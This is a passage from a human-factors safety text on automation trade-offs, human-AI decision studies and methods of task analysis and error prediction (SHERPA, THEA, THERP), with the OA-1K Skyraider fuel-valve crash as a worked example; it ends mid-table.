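A 2014 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Linda Onnasch tested the trade-off that Bainbridge's argument implies. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if a system automated a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action, or the same stage more fully. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the expected pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

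The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by performance, treating conditions as tied when the difference between them was not statistically significant. They calculated a rank correlation for each experiment and averaged the results. A correlation of +1 means performance rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means there was no consistent relation.

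| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the operator had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and somewhat lower workload, but also with worse performance when operators had to take over and less situation awareness. The workload result is the least consistent, since two experiments found a strong increase. These averages show the direction of the effects but not their size in seconds or errors.

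The trade-off was steeper in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected the action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for takeover. This is probably because people who choose the action themselves have to keep track of the situation, so they are better prepared when the automation stops. But only two of the six experiments measured takeover, so the −0.90 is a weak basis for a design rule. In 14 of the 18 experiments the participants were students, and in another they were Air Force personnel who were new to the task.

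### Studies with professional operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the trade-off holds for skilled people doing complex work. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to them. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), they reanalysed four nuclear simulator studies, most of them from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway.

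Two of the studies were exploratory. In the 2009 study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers searched the results for signs that operators had lost track of the plant and flagged 17 probable cases, against 127 with no such sign. After experts examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. The 1998 study used six realistic scenarios that experts had classified by level of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from technical measures, such as how long each automatic device was active, they could justify almost any answer. The degree of automation is much harder to define in a working plant than in an experiment where the researcher sets it.

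The other two studies were controlled experiments on computerised procedures. In the first, on a French simulator in 2002, participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures, and automation had no effect on their awareness, their workload or their performance after a failure. This is limited evidence about professional crews, because most participants were engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the system.

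The second experiment is the strongest challenge to the trade-off. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied eight licensed crews on a full-scale simulator, each under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedures. A valve stuck open while the crews were testing the system that relieves excess pressure, and later events in the scenario required them to deal with it again. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose as automation increased. The researchers found no effect of automation on workload or on how well crews handled the failure.

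Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system did not. The experiment therefore tested whether automation helps crews handle a plant fault, not how well they manage without it.
- The researchers did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance after a failure.
- The awareness measure asked operators how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
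- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The operators themselves reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased, and the researchers gave this too little weight.

Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the objection about sample size by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. They also argued that operators' impressions might reflect unfamiliarity with a new system. The first two objections are harder to answer. The experiment is good evidence that automating procedures does not necessarily make skilled crews worse at handling a plant fault, but it does not show how they would perform if the procedure system gave them a wrong step.

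Given this dispute, designers should not predict the size of a performance loss, in seconds or percentage points, from the degree of automation. They should test how well the intended operators take over during a realistic failure. Skraaning describes plans at Halden for experiments in which the automation hides a process fault or several automatic systems work against each other. These would come closer to the failures that concern Bainbridge.

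### Supervising AI

AI decision aids put people in the supervisor's role in many more jobs. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone (g = −0.23).

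People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In a bird identification task with an AI that was also 73% accurate, people reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

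In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This common safeguard did not work reliably. Showing the AI's confidence or its explanations made no significant difference on average. AI systems have improved greatly since 2023, so a human check is now more likely to lower accuracy on tasks like these, though organisations may still want one for legal or ethical reasons.

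Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They recoded all 74 papers in the earlier analysis. Typically, people made 30 decisions in a single session, without practice and without finding out whether they had been right. Only ten papers included such feedback. Among experiments that showed the AI's explanations, people working with the AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when they got no feedback (g = −0.31), and tended to do better when they got it (g = +0.30, with a range of uncertainty that includes zero). No experiment varied only the feedback, so other differences could explain the result. The result fits Bainbridge's point that people build working knowledge only by using it and seeing what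 happens.

Medicine provides some evidence about lost practice. During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025) reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they did not. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) notes that recent studies of everyday practice have questioned whether the software helps as much as early trials suggested.

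The same software may weaken doctors' performance when they work without it. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study with direct evidence of this, by Budzyń and colleagues. In procedures that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised and covered only three months before and three months after the introduction, so a change in the patients or the season could account for some of the drop. Hospitals should still take the result seriously, because the software will sometimes be unavailable.

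The timing of the automation's advice may also matter. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports signs of over-reliance in a randomised trial in which an AI made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient and forming their own ideas. An earlier randomised study that it cites found that access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

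Drivers of partly automated cars have to supervise the system without the training an operator would receive. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to combine studies with mixed conclusions. Some found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on. Workload alone is a poor test of whether a driver could take over, because it does not show what the driver is attending to.

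### Designing for takeover

A team that expects a person to take over should compare the time available with the time that person needs to notice the problem, understand it and act. Bainbridge says the response must be automatic if harm follows within seconds, and that the process should not be built if that response cannot be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She considers manual shutdown reasonable if the operator can safely take several minutes to work out what is wrong. Between those cases, operators can save time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking, and the machine should carry out any steps they do not have time for.

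The time available also depends on when the operator learns of the fault. Suppose a fault would make a tank overflow in ten minutes. For the first six minutes the controller compensates by opening the drain further, so the level alarm sounds with only four minutes left. An operator who needs three minutes to find the cause and two to close the inlet will be a minute too late. If a second alarm detects the unusual drain position two minutes after the fault begins, the operator has eight minutes.

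Task allocation has to include time for operators to practise. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, time on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but teaching fast reactions takes a realistic one. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training should also cover general methods of diagnosis. The aviation committee advises pilots to fly by hand regularly and to know how to disconnect the autopilot quickly. Where people work with a decision aid, the organisation should sometimes measure how well they do without it and tell them the results.

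The display should show the automation's mode, its target and how much control effort it is using to hold that target. Automation should fail obviously. Bainbridge warns against copying the human ability to get gradually worse under strain, because a gradual decline is hard to notice. If operators have to check the computer's individual decisions, it has to make them by a method and at a pace that people can follow, even if another method would be more efficient.

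No task allocation should rely on someone noticing a rare failure just by watching. If a design lists "the operator monitors the system" as a safeguard, the team should name the alarm and explain how anyone would find out that it had failed. Adding more alarms can also cause problems, because a panel full of flashing lights confuses people. Bainbridge also advises against staging computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system.

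The team should then reconsider who chooses the action. If a person may have to take over, the 2014 meta-analysis gives some reason to let them keep making part of that choice in normal operation. If the machine is clearly better at the decision, a person who approves each case may only add errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the machine only the parts of a task that it does better and leaving the rest to people. They found only three experiments that divided the work this way in advance, and the average gain (g = +0.22) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

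## Describing a task and finding where it can go wrong

Once a team has decided what people will do, it can describe each task and search it for likely errors. Analysts will probably miss an error at a step that the description leaves out. A careful analysis of one task can take several people a full day, and a large site has hundreds of tasks, so the team first has to choose which ones to analyze.

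### Choosing the tasks

Managers at a chemical works in Runcorn, England, tried to list every task in one plant area and rate how critical each was, but gave up when the list ran into the hundreds. An older site rule treated a whole procedure as critical if it contained one critical step. On the more hazardous plants, this made a large proportion of the procedures critical, which created an unrealistic training load and drew attention away from the most important steps. Brunold and Mattock's *Development of a Task Analysis Programme Addressing Safety Critical Tasks* describes what the site did instead.

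One analysis covered only tasks that could start a major accident, prevent it or limit its effects. *Critical task analysis* (2026), a paper from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, defines critical tasks by their role as barriers. These are tasks an organisation expects people to do to prevent an incident or stop it escalating, including maintaining physical barriers. Testing a gas detector is therefore critical, even though a mistake in the test causes no immediate harm.

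Britain's regulations on major accident hazards, called COMAH, require sites to identify such tasks and look for possible human failures in them. HSE gave the Runcorn site a list of typical examples. Loading a road tanker, filling drums by hand and draining water from the bottom of a storage tank can each start an accident. Other tasks keep a safeguard working, such as recalibrating a safety instrument or testing an automatic trip, which shuts equipment down when a limit is reached. The list also includes closing valves by hand after a gas alarm, which limits an accident that has already begun.

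Analysts can find these tasks by scoring a long list of tasks or by starting from the hazards. Henderson and Hunter (2018), in *Developments in Human Factors Critical Task Reviews (HFCTR)*, draw on more than ten years of consulting at COMAH sites and prefer to start from the hazards. In their experience, a scoring system can rank a task highly when it is merely complicated or matters only for production. They use scores afterwards to put the critical tasks in order.

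A bow-tie diagram is a convenient starting point for identifying critical tasks. It has a dangerous event in the middle, its causes and the controls that prevent it on the left, and its consequences and the controls that limit them on the right. For example, a tank overflow might be prevented by an operator responding to a high-level alarm and by an automatic trip. The critical tasks would then include responding to the alarm and testing and maintaining the trip. NOPSEMA also puts human error in the diagram, as something that can defeat a control.

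At Runcorn, a team of operators, engineers and technical staff took each plant unit in turn and put four questions to every task that looked dangerous:

1. Could an error lead to a death, several severe injuries or comparable harm to the environment? If not, the task is not critical.
2. Does an engineered safeguard protect against the error? If so, the task is at level 4, the least critical.
3. Does an independent procedural safeguard protect against it? If so, the task is at level 3.
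4. Could somebody detect the situation and recover in time? If so, the task is at level 2, and if not, at level 1.

The site chose levels 1 and 2 for full analysis. These levels included about 70 tasks, each taking roughly one team-day plus preparation, and the site spread the work over five years. Sometimes the discussion alone was enough, because the team saw a simple way to reduce the risk, such as fitting a blank flange to a drain point. Brunold and Mattock count these quick improvements among the most valuable results of the programme.

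The questions have a weak point at level 4, where a task is given lower priority because a safeguard exists. Somebody has to maintain that safeguard, and operators may have reasons to bypass it. Henderson and Hunter therefore want analysts to analyse the testing of a trip separately and to ask whether operators would ever find it convenient to defeat an interlock.

Teams also need to agree on what they mean by a task. Some people use the word for a whole activity, such as unloading a tanker, and others for one important step, such as connecting the hose. Henderson and Hunter choose the whole activity, because the danger at one step often depends on earlier ones. They give the example of removing a pig from the trap at the end of a pipeline. A pig is a device that travels through the pipe. Opening the trap door is the obviously critical step, but it is safe only if the crew have already isolated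 the trap and released the pressure.

### Hierarchical task analysis

Hierarchical task analysis divides the goal of a task into sub-goals, then divides those until it reaches operations, which are single physical or mental actions. NOPSEMA's example is the six-monthly service of a crane. One sub-goal is to inspect the slew bearing, on which the crane turns, and its bolts. Part of that is taking a grease sample, which includes the operations of cleaning the grease from the lip, filling a container and labelling it. NOPSEMA recommends writing each operation as a verb with an object. This makes it easier to search for possible errors later, because a person can picture ways to fail at "label the sample" but not at "sample quality".

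The hierarchy does not show when people do each part, so the analyst adds plans. NOPSEMA lists six kinds.

| Plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Linear | Close the valve, lock it, then hang the warning tag |
| Any order | Check the oil, the coolant and the belts |
| Simultaneous | Hold down the test button while watching the gauge |
| Branching | If the bolt is loose, tighten it; if not, go on to the next one |
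| Cyclical | Drain the tank a little at a time until no more water comes out |
| Selection | Start the pump, then fill from either the main tank or the reserve |

Doing the right operations in the wrong order can cause an accident. Fields and colleagues analyse how two airline pilots respond when air traffic control gives them a new altitude. One pilot receives the instruction, confirms it with the other and reads it back to the controller. The other pilot then sets the new altitude and updates the flight plan, and both monitor the result. The plan for these six sub-goals is "1 triggers (2; if confirmed then 3;4;5;6)". The semicolons mean "then", and the condition rules out changing the flight path before the pilots have agreed that they can comply. The sub-goals in the plans should also match those in the hierarchy exactly, which gives a simple check of the analysis.

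Analysts collect the information by watching the work, interviewing people who do it and reading the procedures. They disagree about how much the analysis adds when a good written procedure already exists. The team at Runcorn found little value in converting a detailed procedure into a hierarchy and stopped doing it. Henderson and Hunter report that workshops uncovered fundamental problems even though sites had often just reviewed the procedures they were analysing. Occasionally a site stopped doing a task altogether because the discussion showed that it achieved little or added other risks. They say the earlier reviews missed these problems because usually one person reads the document alone and makes a couple of small changes.

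These experiences are compatible if what matters is discussing why people do each step, not the format of the document. A procedure written as one long list of actions gives people no reason to ask why, while one already arranged by purpose may need no conversion. Both papers recommend having people who do the task in the room, and Brunold and Mattock also consider it essential to walk through the task on the plant before searching for errors.

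### When to stop dividing

The right amount of detail in a task analysis depends on its purpose. An analysis for planning training can stop at a higher level than one for designing a control panel, which may need every hand movement. To find errors, Fields and colleagues advise starting with fairly high-level goals and describing single actions only where the task seems to need it. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Boring (2014) recommends dividing tasks until the analyst can examine specific opportunities for error, and dropping tasks where an error is unlikely or would do no harm.

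Some steps deserve more attention than others, even in a critical task. When unloading a ship, an operator who forgets to remove the locking pin from the loading arm only causes a delay, because the arm will not move, but one who leaves a drain valve open on the loading line may cause a spill. Marking every step as critical gives the reader no more guidance than marking none. Yet some procedures require a signature for each step, and Henderson and Hunter often hear the objection that every step is important.

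They suggest a simple score that multiplies the hazard by the weakness of the protection, but they do not yet formally use it. Responding to a high-level alarm scores 1 if an automatic trip backs up the operator and 2 if not. Handing the paperwork back to the tanker driver scores 0.

The level of detail also affects the probabilities that analysts calculate later. Suppose one analyst treats "isolate the pump" as a single action with an error probability of 0.01. Another splits it into closing the valve, with an error probability of 0.01, and checking it, with a 0.1 probability of missing an error. Multiplying these gives 0.001, ten times lower. But a technician who has gone to the wrong pump will probably check the wrong valve too, so the two failures tend to happen together and 0.001 is too low. Splitting a task can also raise the result. If a task has ten steps and an error at any of them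 makes it fail, an error probability of 0.003 per step gives about 0.03 for the task, ten times the result of applying 0.003 to the task as a whole.

Boring describes how differences in the way teams analysed a task affected their results in the Ispra study, a European exercise that compared methods of human reliability analysis. In the first phase, teams identified different failures, so the organisers could hardly compare the results. In the second, all the teams assessed the same failure, but some divided it more finely and got lower probabilities. These teams had not properly allowed for one error making the next more likely, and the study considered their figures unrealistically low. In the third phase, everyone used the same division of the task, and much of the disagreement disappeared. Boring recommends searching for errors in detail, then grouping all the actions that lead to the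 same equipment failure before estimating probabilities.

### The worked example: a fuel valve check

The OA-1K Skyraider II is a two-seat, single-engine US Air Force special operations aircraft derived from a crop duster. On nearly every flight, according to Air Force Times, the crew check the fuselage fuel tank valve by briefly opening it. The pilot opens it by pulling a silver lever backwards. A red handle about five inches away shuts off all fuel to the engine when turned, and is normally used only in an emergency.

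On 23 October 2025, near Oklahoma City, a pilot in training turned the red handle when the instructor called for the check, shutting off the fuel. The Air Force's special operations command gives this as the official cause of the crash that followed. The pilot noticed four to five seconds later and turned the handle back, according to the investigators' report as quoted in The Aviationist's *Pilot’s Accidental Fuel Shutoff Caused OA-1K Skyraider II Crash* (2026). Air Data News' *US Air Force blames pilot error for first OA-1K Skyraider II crash* (2026) puts the delay at roughly 20 seconds, but the figure quoted from the report is the better one to use. The engine was already running down when the pilot restored the fuel, and it did not restart. The aircraft came down in a field and was destroyed, but the crew were unhurt.

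The accident happened in the Block 1 version of the OA-1K, in which a large power lever partly hides the silver lever but leaves the red handle in clear view. Of the pilot's 37.3 hours in the OA-1K, 34.1 were in the Block 0 version, where the power lever is smaller and does not hide the silver one. White (2026), in *An Air Force special operations prop plane crashed*, gives the total as 19 flights, so the pilot had probably done the check fewer than 20 times, mostly with the silver lever in plain view.

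The Runcorn questions would have picked out this task if it had been on the list to be screened. An error in it can kill, so it passes the first question. No engineered safeguard kept the fuel flowing once the handle had turned, and an instructor is a weak procedural safeguard if he or she learns of the error only when the engine loses power. The answer to the last question depends on whether a crew could restart the engine in the height available, so the check would be rated level 1 or 2, and either level qualifies for full analysis. However, a brief functional check is easy to leave off the list, because its purpose is to make the flight safer.

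A task analysis might look like this.

| Step | Goal or operation | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Check that the fuselage tank valve works | 1 triggers (2; 3; 4) |
| 1 | Hear the instructor's call for the check | |
| 2 | Open the valve | 2.1; 2.2 |
| 2.1 | Find the silver lever | |
| 2.2 | Pull it backwards | |
| 3 | Confirm that the valve has opened | |
| 4 | Push the lever forwards again | |

Steps 3 and 4 are inferred from the purpose of the check, so the real checklist may word them differently. An analyst would watch crews at work to settle this, and also need to find out which indication shows the pilot that the valve has opened.

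Splitting step 2 into finding the lever and pulling it draws attention to the step that the Block 1 cockpit makes harder. An analyst who stopped at "open the valve" might see one easy movement that the pilot had made many times.

### Searching with guide words

Guide words prompt the analyst to imagine departures from each step. The idea comes from process engineering, where teams examine a pipe or vessel by asking about more flow, less flow, reverse flow and so on. Fields and colleagues adapted a set from the nuclear industry, which includes:

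- omission, leaving the step out
- substitution, doing something else or using the wrong object
- insertion, adding an action that does not belong
- wrong order
- repetition
- wrong amount, such as too much, too little, too long or too short

Their list also has a general category for doing the right step incorrectly. The table applies the six words above to the valve check.

| Step | Omission | Substitution | Insertion | Wrong order | Repetition | Wrong amount |
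|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hear the call | Misses it | Takes it for another item | Acts without a call | Acts before the call ends | Does the check twice | Hears only part |
| 2.1 Find the lever | Reaches without looking | Takes the red handle for the lever | Knocks another control | Reaches before hearing which item | Looks away and has to start again | Looks too briefly |
| 2.2 Pull it back | Does not move it | Turns the red handle | Moves the power lever as well | Pulls it during another item | Pulls it again, with no effect | Opens the valve only partly |
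| 3 Confirm | Skips it | Reads the wrong indication | Adjusts something while looking | Looks before the valve has moved | Looks twice, harmlessly | Glances too briefly |
| 4 Push it forward | Leaves the valve open | Turns the red handle | Moves the power lever as well | Closes it before confirming | Pushes it again, with no effect | Closes it only partly |

Most of these errors would waste a few seconds or make the check less useful. Three substitutions, at steps 2.1, 2.2 and 4, can cut off the engine's fuel. The one at step 4 is easy to overlook because the accident happened during opening, but the pilot reaches for the same lever again to close the valve. In a risk assessment, all three would belong to one event, the engine losing its fuel because of the check. The effect of leaving the valve open depends on the fuel system, so an engineer who knows that system would have to judge it.

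Anyone who fills in the table after October 2025 knows which cells to look at. Before then, "substitution" would have been less helpful, because a pilot can reach for almost any control in the cockpit. Fields and colleagues admit this difficulty with errors of doing something wrong rather than leaving something out. For the simple task of entering an altitude in a display window, they find three kinds of substitution. The pilot can do something other than enter the figure, enter it in another device, or enter a different figure.

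An analyst can narrow the search by listing, for each action, the controls that are within easy reach, have similar names or work in a similar way, and then asking what each would do if someone operated it by mistake. In the OA-1K, the fuselage fuel tank valve and the fuel shutoff valve meet the first two conditions, as they have similar names and are about five inches apart. They differ in colour, and the pilot pulls one and turns the other. Those differences did not prevent confusion on this occasion, although a designer could reasonably have expected them to.

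### SHERPA

SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, is a more detailed method of the same kind. David Embrey developed it in the 1980s, and most critical task reviews at British COMAH sites use methods derived from it. It uses 24 error types rather than six or seven general words, and divides them into five groups: actions, checks, retrieving information, communicating it and selecting between options. The analyst classifies each step at the bottom of the hierarchy by the kind of activity it involves and considers only the errors in that group. Action errors include acting for too long, in the wrong direction or on the wrong object, and checking errors include omitting the check or checking the wrong thing.

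For each credible error, the analyst records the consequence and the chance of recovery, along with possible remedies if the purpose is to improve a design. Part of the record for the valve check might read as follows.

| Step | Error type | What happens | Consequence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information not obtained | The pilot misses the call | The crew skip the check | The instructor can repeat the call |
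| 2.2 | Wrong operation on wrong object | The pilot turns the red handle | The engine loses its fuel | Turning it back restores the fuel but not the engine |
| 2.2 | Operation incomplete | The lever stops part of the way | The result of the check is doubtful | The pilot can pull again |
| 3 | Check omitted | The pilot looks away | A faulty valve goes unnoticed | Perhaps none until the crew need that tank |
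| 4 | Operation omitted | The lever stays back | Depends on the fuel system | A later look at the lever |

In this example, the recovery column differs most from what an analyst might assume. Correcting an error within five seconds would be quick enough in most tasks, but here turning the handle back does not amount to a recovery. To recognise this, the analyst would need to know how a turboprop engine behaves when its fuel stops and starts again, and some people in the workshop may not know that.

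An error type describes what went wrong but not why. Henderson and Hunter call what went wrong the failure mode and the reason for it the failure mechanism, and they found that people often confuse the two. If an operator fails to open a valve, for example, the mechanism may be a slip, a lapse, a mistake or a violation. Because listing every mechanism for every step takes too long, Henderson and Hunter look for the important failure modes first and ask about mechanisms only for those.

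How an error happens affects the choice of remedy. A better view of the lever would help more if the OA-1K pilot mistook one control for the other, as the investigators concluded, than if the pilot knew which was which but made the wrong hand movement by accident. A device that physically prevented the error would work in either case.

Analysts then look at performance-shaping factors, the conditions that make an error more or less likely. Henderson and Hunter separate task factors, such as labels and layout, from general ones, such as fatigue and staffing. A workshop can judge task factors well. When asked about fatigue, participants tend to reply that they are tired but that the task has nothing to do with it, so a site may do better to assess general factors separately. A workshop on the valve check could have discussed two performance-shaping factors, the hidden lever and the pilot's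 3.2 hours in the Block 1 version.

SHERPA's original list barely covers decisions. Boring recommends adding four types: a correct decision based on wrong or missing information, an incorrect decision based on the right information, an incorrect decision based on wrong or missing information, and failing to decide at all. The valve check involves almost no decisions, but the crew does have to make decisions when responding to a stopped engine. That response is a separate critical task and needs its own analysis.

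SHERPA takes a lot of time, and Henderson and Hunter warn that a team that first works through every error type for the trivial steps can be too demoralised to think properly about the important ones. They begin by asking the team for the worst thing that could go wrong, match the answers to the error types, and then use the list to prompt for whatever the team left out.

### The THEA questions

Fields and colleagues at the University of York developed THEA for engineers who have an early design and perhaps no written procedure yet. The analyst describes a scenario and then works through 18 questions, based on a model in which a person forms a goal, makes a plan, acts, and perceives and interprets the result. An error can begin at any of these steps. The method produces a list of problems for the designers to solve and does not estimate error probabilities.

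Fields and colleagues applied the questions to the example from the section on dividing the work, in which a patrol aircraft loses two engines to a bird strike at 200 feet. They found answers to twelve questions. Where they gave no consequence, the last column of the table adds a likely one.

| Question | Answer for the bird strike | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | | |
| Does something prompt each goal? | Warnings prompt the first shutdown, but little prompts the later steps | Omitting or delaying those steps |
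| Do goals conflict? | Gaining power conflicts with shutting down an engine | Deciding too late |
| **Plans** | | |
| Are there well-practised plans? | Crews practise each drill but not switching between drills | Getting the priorities wrong |
| Can the crew choose actions on the spot, or must they plan ahead? | They decide on the spot when to shut an engine down | Choosing a bad moment |
| Are any plans alike? | The engine fire and engine failure drills are similar, and crews practise the fire drill more | Using the fire drill on an engine that has only failed |
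| **Actions** | | |
| Are any actions difficult? | The switch for ticking off completed steps is in an awkward place | Omitting or repeating a step |
| Are some actions unavailable at times? | Each extinguisher shot works only once | Confusing the buttons for the two shots |
| Does the right action depend on the mode? | The safe flap setting depends on speed | Retracting the flaps too early and stalling |
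| Do the controls or displays need extra actions? | Pilots have to switch between warnings and tick off steps | Running short of time |
| **Perception and interpretation** | | |
| Can the crew perceive changes? | They can for the engine controls, less so for the electronic checklist | Not knowing whether a drill is complete |
| Does anything need continuous attention? | Someone has to time 30 seconds between extinguisher shots | Firing the second shot at the wrong time |
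| Can the crew tell the state of the system? | The display shows their progress only if they have ticked off the steps | Losing their place |

Five of the twelve answers involve the electronic checklist, which designers had added partly to make up for the missing flight engineer. An analyst who applied guide words only to the printed fire drill would probably miss these problems, since ticking off a step on a screen is not part of the drill. Guide words are a more direct way to find errors such as closing the wrong throttle. Because the aircraft was still a design, Fields and colleagues had no operating records to check their answers against. The example therefore shows what sort of problems the questions can reveal, but not how many of them real crews would have.

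The other six questions produced nothing for the bird strike, but some are useful for the valve check. One is whether a person can achieve the goal without completing all its parts. Fields and colleagues give the example of a photocopier that lets people make their copies and leave without their card. In the OA-1K, the pilot learns whether the valve works by opening it, so closing it is the step he or she is most likely to forget.

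Another question is whether the person can perceive the effect of an action immediately. With the red handle, the person could perceive it within seconds, but that was too long. An analyst who only answers "yes" would miss this, so it is more useful to write down both how long the person needs to notice the error and how long the system can wait for a correction.

THEA suits an early design, and SHERPA suits a task that people already do in a known order. A team that can use both might apply THEA to the busiest scenarios, where people must divide their attention among several tasks, and then apply SHERPA to the critical steps once the procedure exists. Fields and colleagues intended engineers without a human factors background to use THEA, and thought knowledge of the work much more important than that background.

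### How far analysts agree and what they miss

In a 1987 validation study, Murgatroyd and Tait tested predictive human error analysis, a method with almost the same list of error types as SHERPA, on a routine, well-documented equipment calibration task. The method could predict 98% of the errors with serious consequences that had occurred in that task over five years. But this hit rate does not count predicted errors that never happened, so a method that generates a very long list can score well and still give designers little idea of where to start.

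The same study compared two independent analyses of the task. Together they identified 60 errors, and 42 (70%) were common to both. Eleven of the differences came from the analysts' unequal knowledge of the equipment and five from different readings of the procedure.

Two analysts with the same list of error types and the same written procedure are likely to overlook the same things, so they could miss many errors even when they agree this closely. If the 18 errors that only one analyst found divided evenly, each analyst found 51. The method that biologists use to estimate an animal population from two overlapping samples would then put the true total at 51 × 51 / 42, or about 62, which means the two analysts together missed only two errors. But the method assumes that they miss things independently, so the number they missed could be much higher.

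Labels can also make analysts seem to disagree more than they do. One analyst might record the OA-1K pilot's action as the wrong operation on the wrong object, and another as a wrong selection. Both would have predicted the same event, so a fair comparison should count their answers as a match.

Boring explains why risk assessments in the nuclear industry tend to miss errors in which an operator does something that is not in the procedure. Analysts usually start with equipment that can fail, ask how a person might contribute, and look through the procedures for steps that someone could get wrong. They can easily see that an operator might skip a step, but it is much harder to imagine all the extra things an operator might do. Analysts who start from the task and everything around it have a better chance of finding such actions.

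Turning the red handle is not a step in the valve check, so an analyst who went through the checklist asking only what the pilot might leave out would miss that error. An analyst who started from the equipment could still find it by asking which routine tasks bring a hand close to the emergency shutoff. Using both approaches takes little extra work here, because the cockpit has few controls that can stop the engine.

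Even a thorough critical task review considers errors one at a time. Henderson and Hunter see this as a weakness that such reviews share with the engineering methods they are modelled on. A review relies on the analysts to think of every way a failure can arise, and it does not show how ordinary conditions, such as a heavy workload, a short-staffed shift and an unfamiliar task, combine on a particular day. Henderson and Hunter suggest that sites could monitor these conditions and postpone planned work when too many coincide.

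Murgatroyd and Tait's results suggest that choosing participants for their knowledge of the equipment would be an easier improvement. For the valve check, the team would want a pilot who had flown both versions of the aircraft and an engineer who knew what happens to the engine when its fuel stops for five seconds.

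## Estimating how likely an error is

The most dangerous error in the valve check is turning the red fuel shutoff handle instead of pulling the silver lever. The next step is to judge how often pilots would do that. In most methods, the analyst looks up a typical error probability for that kind of task and adjusts it for the conditions in which people do the task.

### When a ranking is enough

An analyst needs a numerical error probability when a decision depends on comparing a risk with a limit. In the cooling example from the first section, an operator has to start the backup by hand once in 1,000 years on average. If the plant may lose all cooling at most once in 100,000 years, the operator can fail no more than once in 100 attempts. An error probability of 0.003 meets that limit and 0.03 does not, so the team has to know which is closer to the truth.

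If the limit were once in 1,000 years, no estimate would be needed, because the plant would meet it even if the operator always failed. Trying a very pessimistic error probability first can save a lot of work.

Design often needs only a rough ranking of errors, which stays the same even if every estimate is three times too high. Swain and Guttmann say their probabilities should be adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for gross comparisons between plants. A ranking can still mislead if the estimates are wrong by different amounts, for example because the analyst ignored time pressure that affects only one of the tasks.

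### THERP

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the oldest of the main methods. The analyst divides a task into steps, lists the errors possible at each step and draws an event tree, in which every step branches into success and failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives that path's probability, and adding the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure gives the error probability for the whole task. In 1983 the NRC published a procedure for this analysis as a companion to Swain and Guttmann's handbook, which contains the tables of probabilities.

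Suppose a control room operator follows a six-step procedure that has no boxes to tick. One step is to turn a switch in a row of switches that differ only in their labels. The 1980 draft of the handbook gives a probability of 0.003 for omitting a step from a short list like this, and the same probability for selecting the wrong switch.

| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The operator omits the step | 0.003 | 0.0030 |
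| The operator does the step but turns the wrong switch | 0.997 × 0.003 | 0.0030 |
| The operator turns the right switch | 0.997 × 0.997 | 0.9940 |

The probabilities of the two failure paths add up to about 0.006. According to the tables, arranging the switches in functional groups could lower the probability of a selection error to 0.001, and drawing lines on the panel to show how the equipment connects could lower it to 0.0005. Boxes to tick could lower the probability of an omission to 0.001 if operators use them properly, but Swain and Guttmann assume that half the time people tick several at once, which makes the boxes useless.

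The tabulated values are for average industrial conditions, so the analyst adjusts them for performance-shaping factors. The main adjustment is for stress and experience:

| Stress | Experienced person | Novice (under six months in the job) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | × 2 | × 2 |
| Optimum, step-by-step task | × 1 | × 1 |
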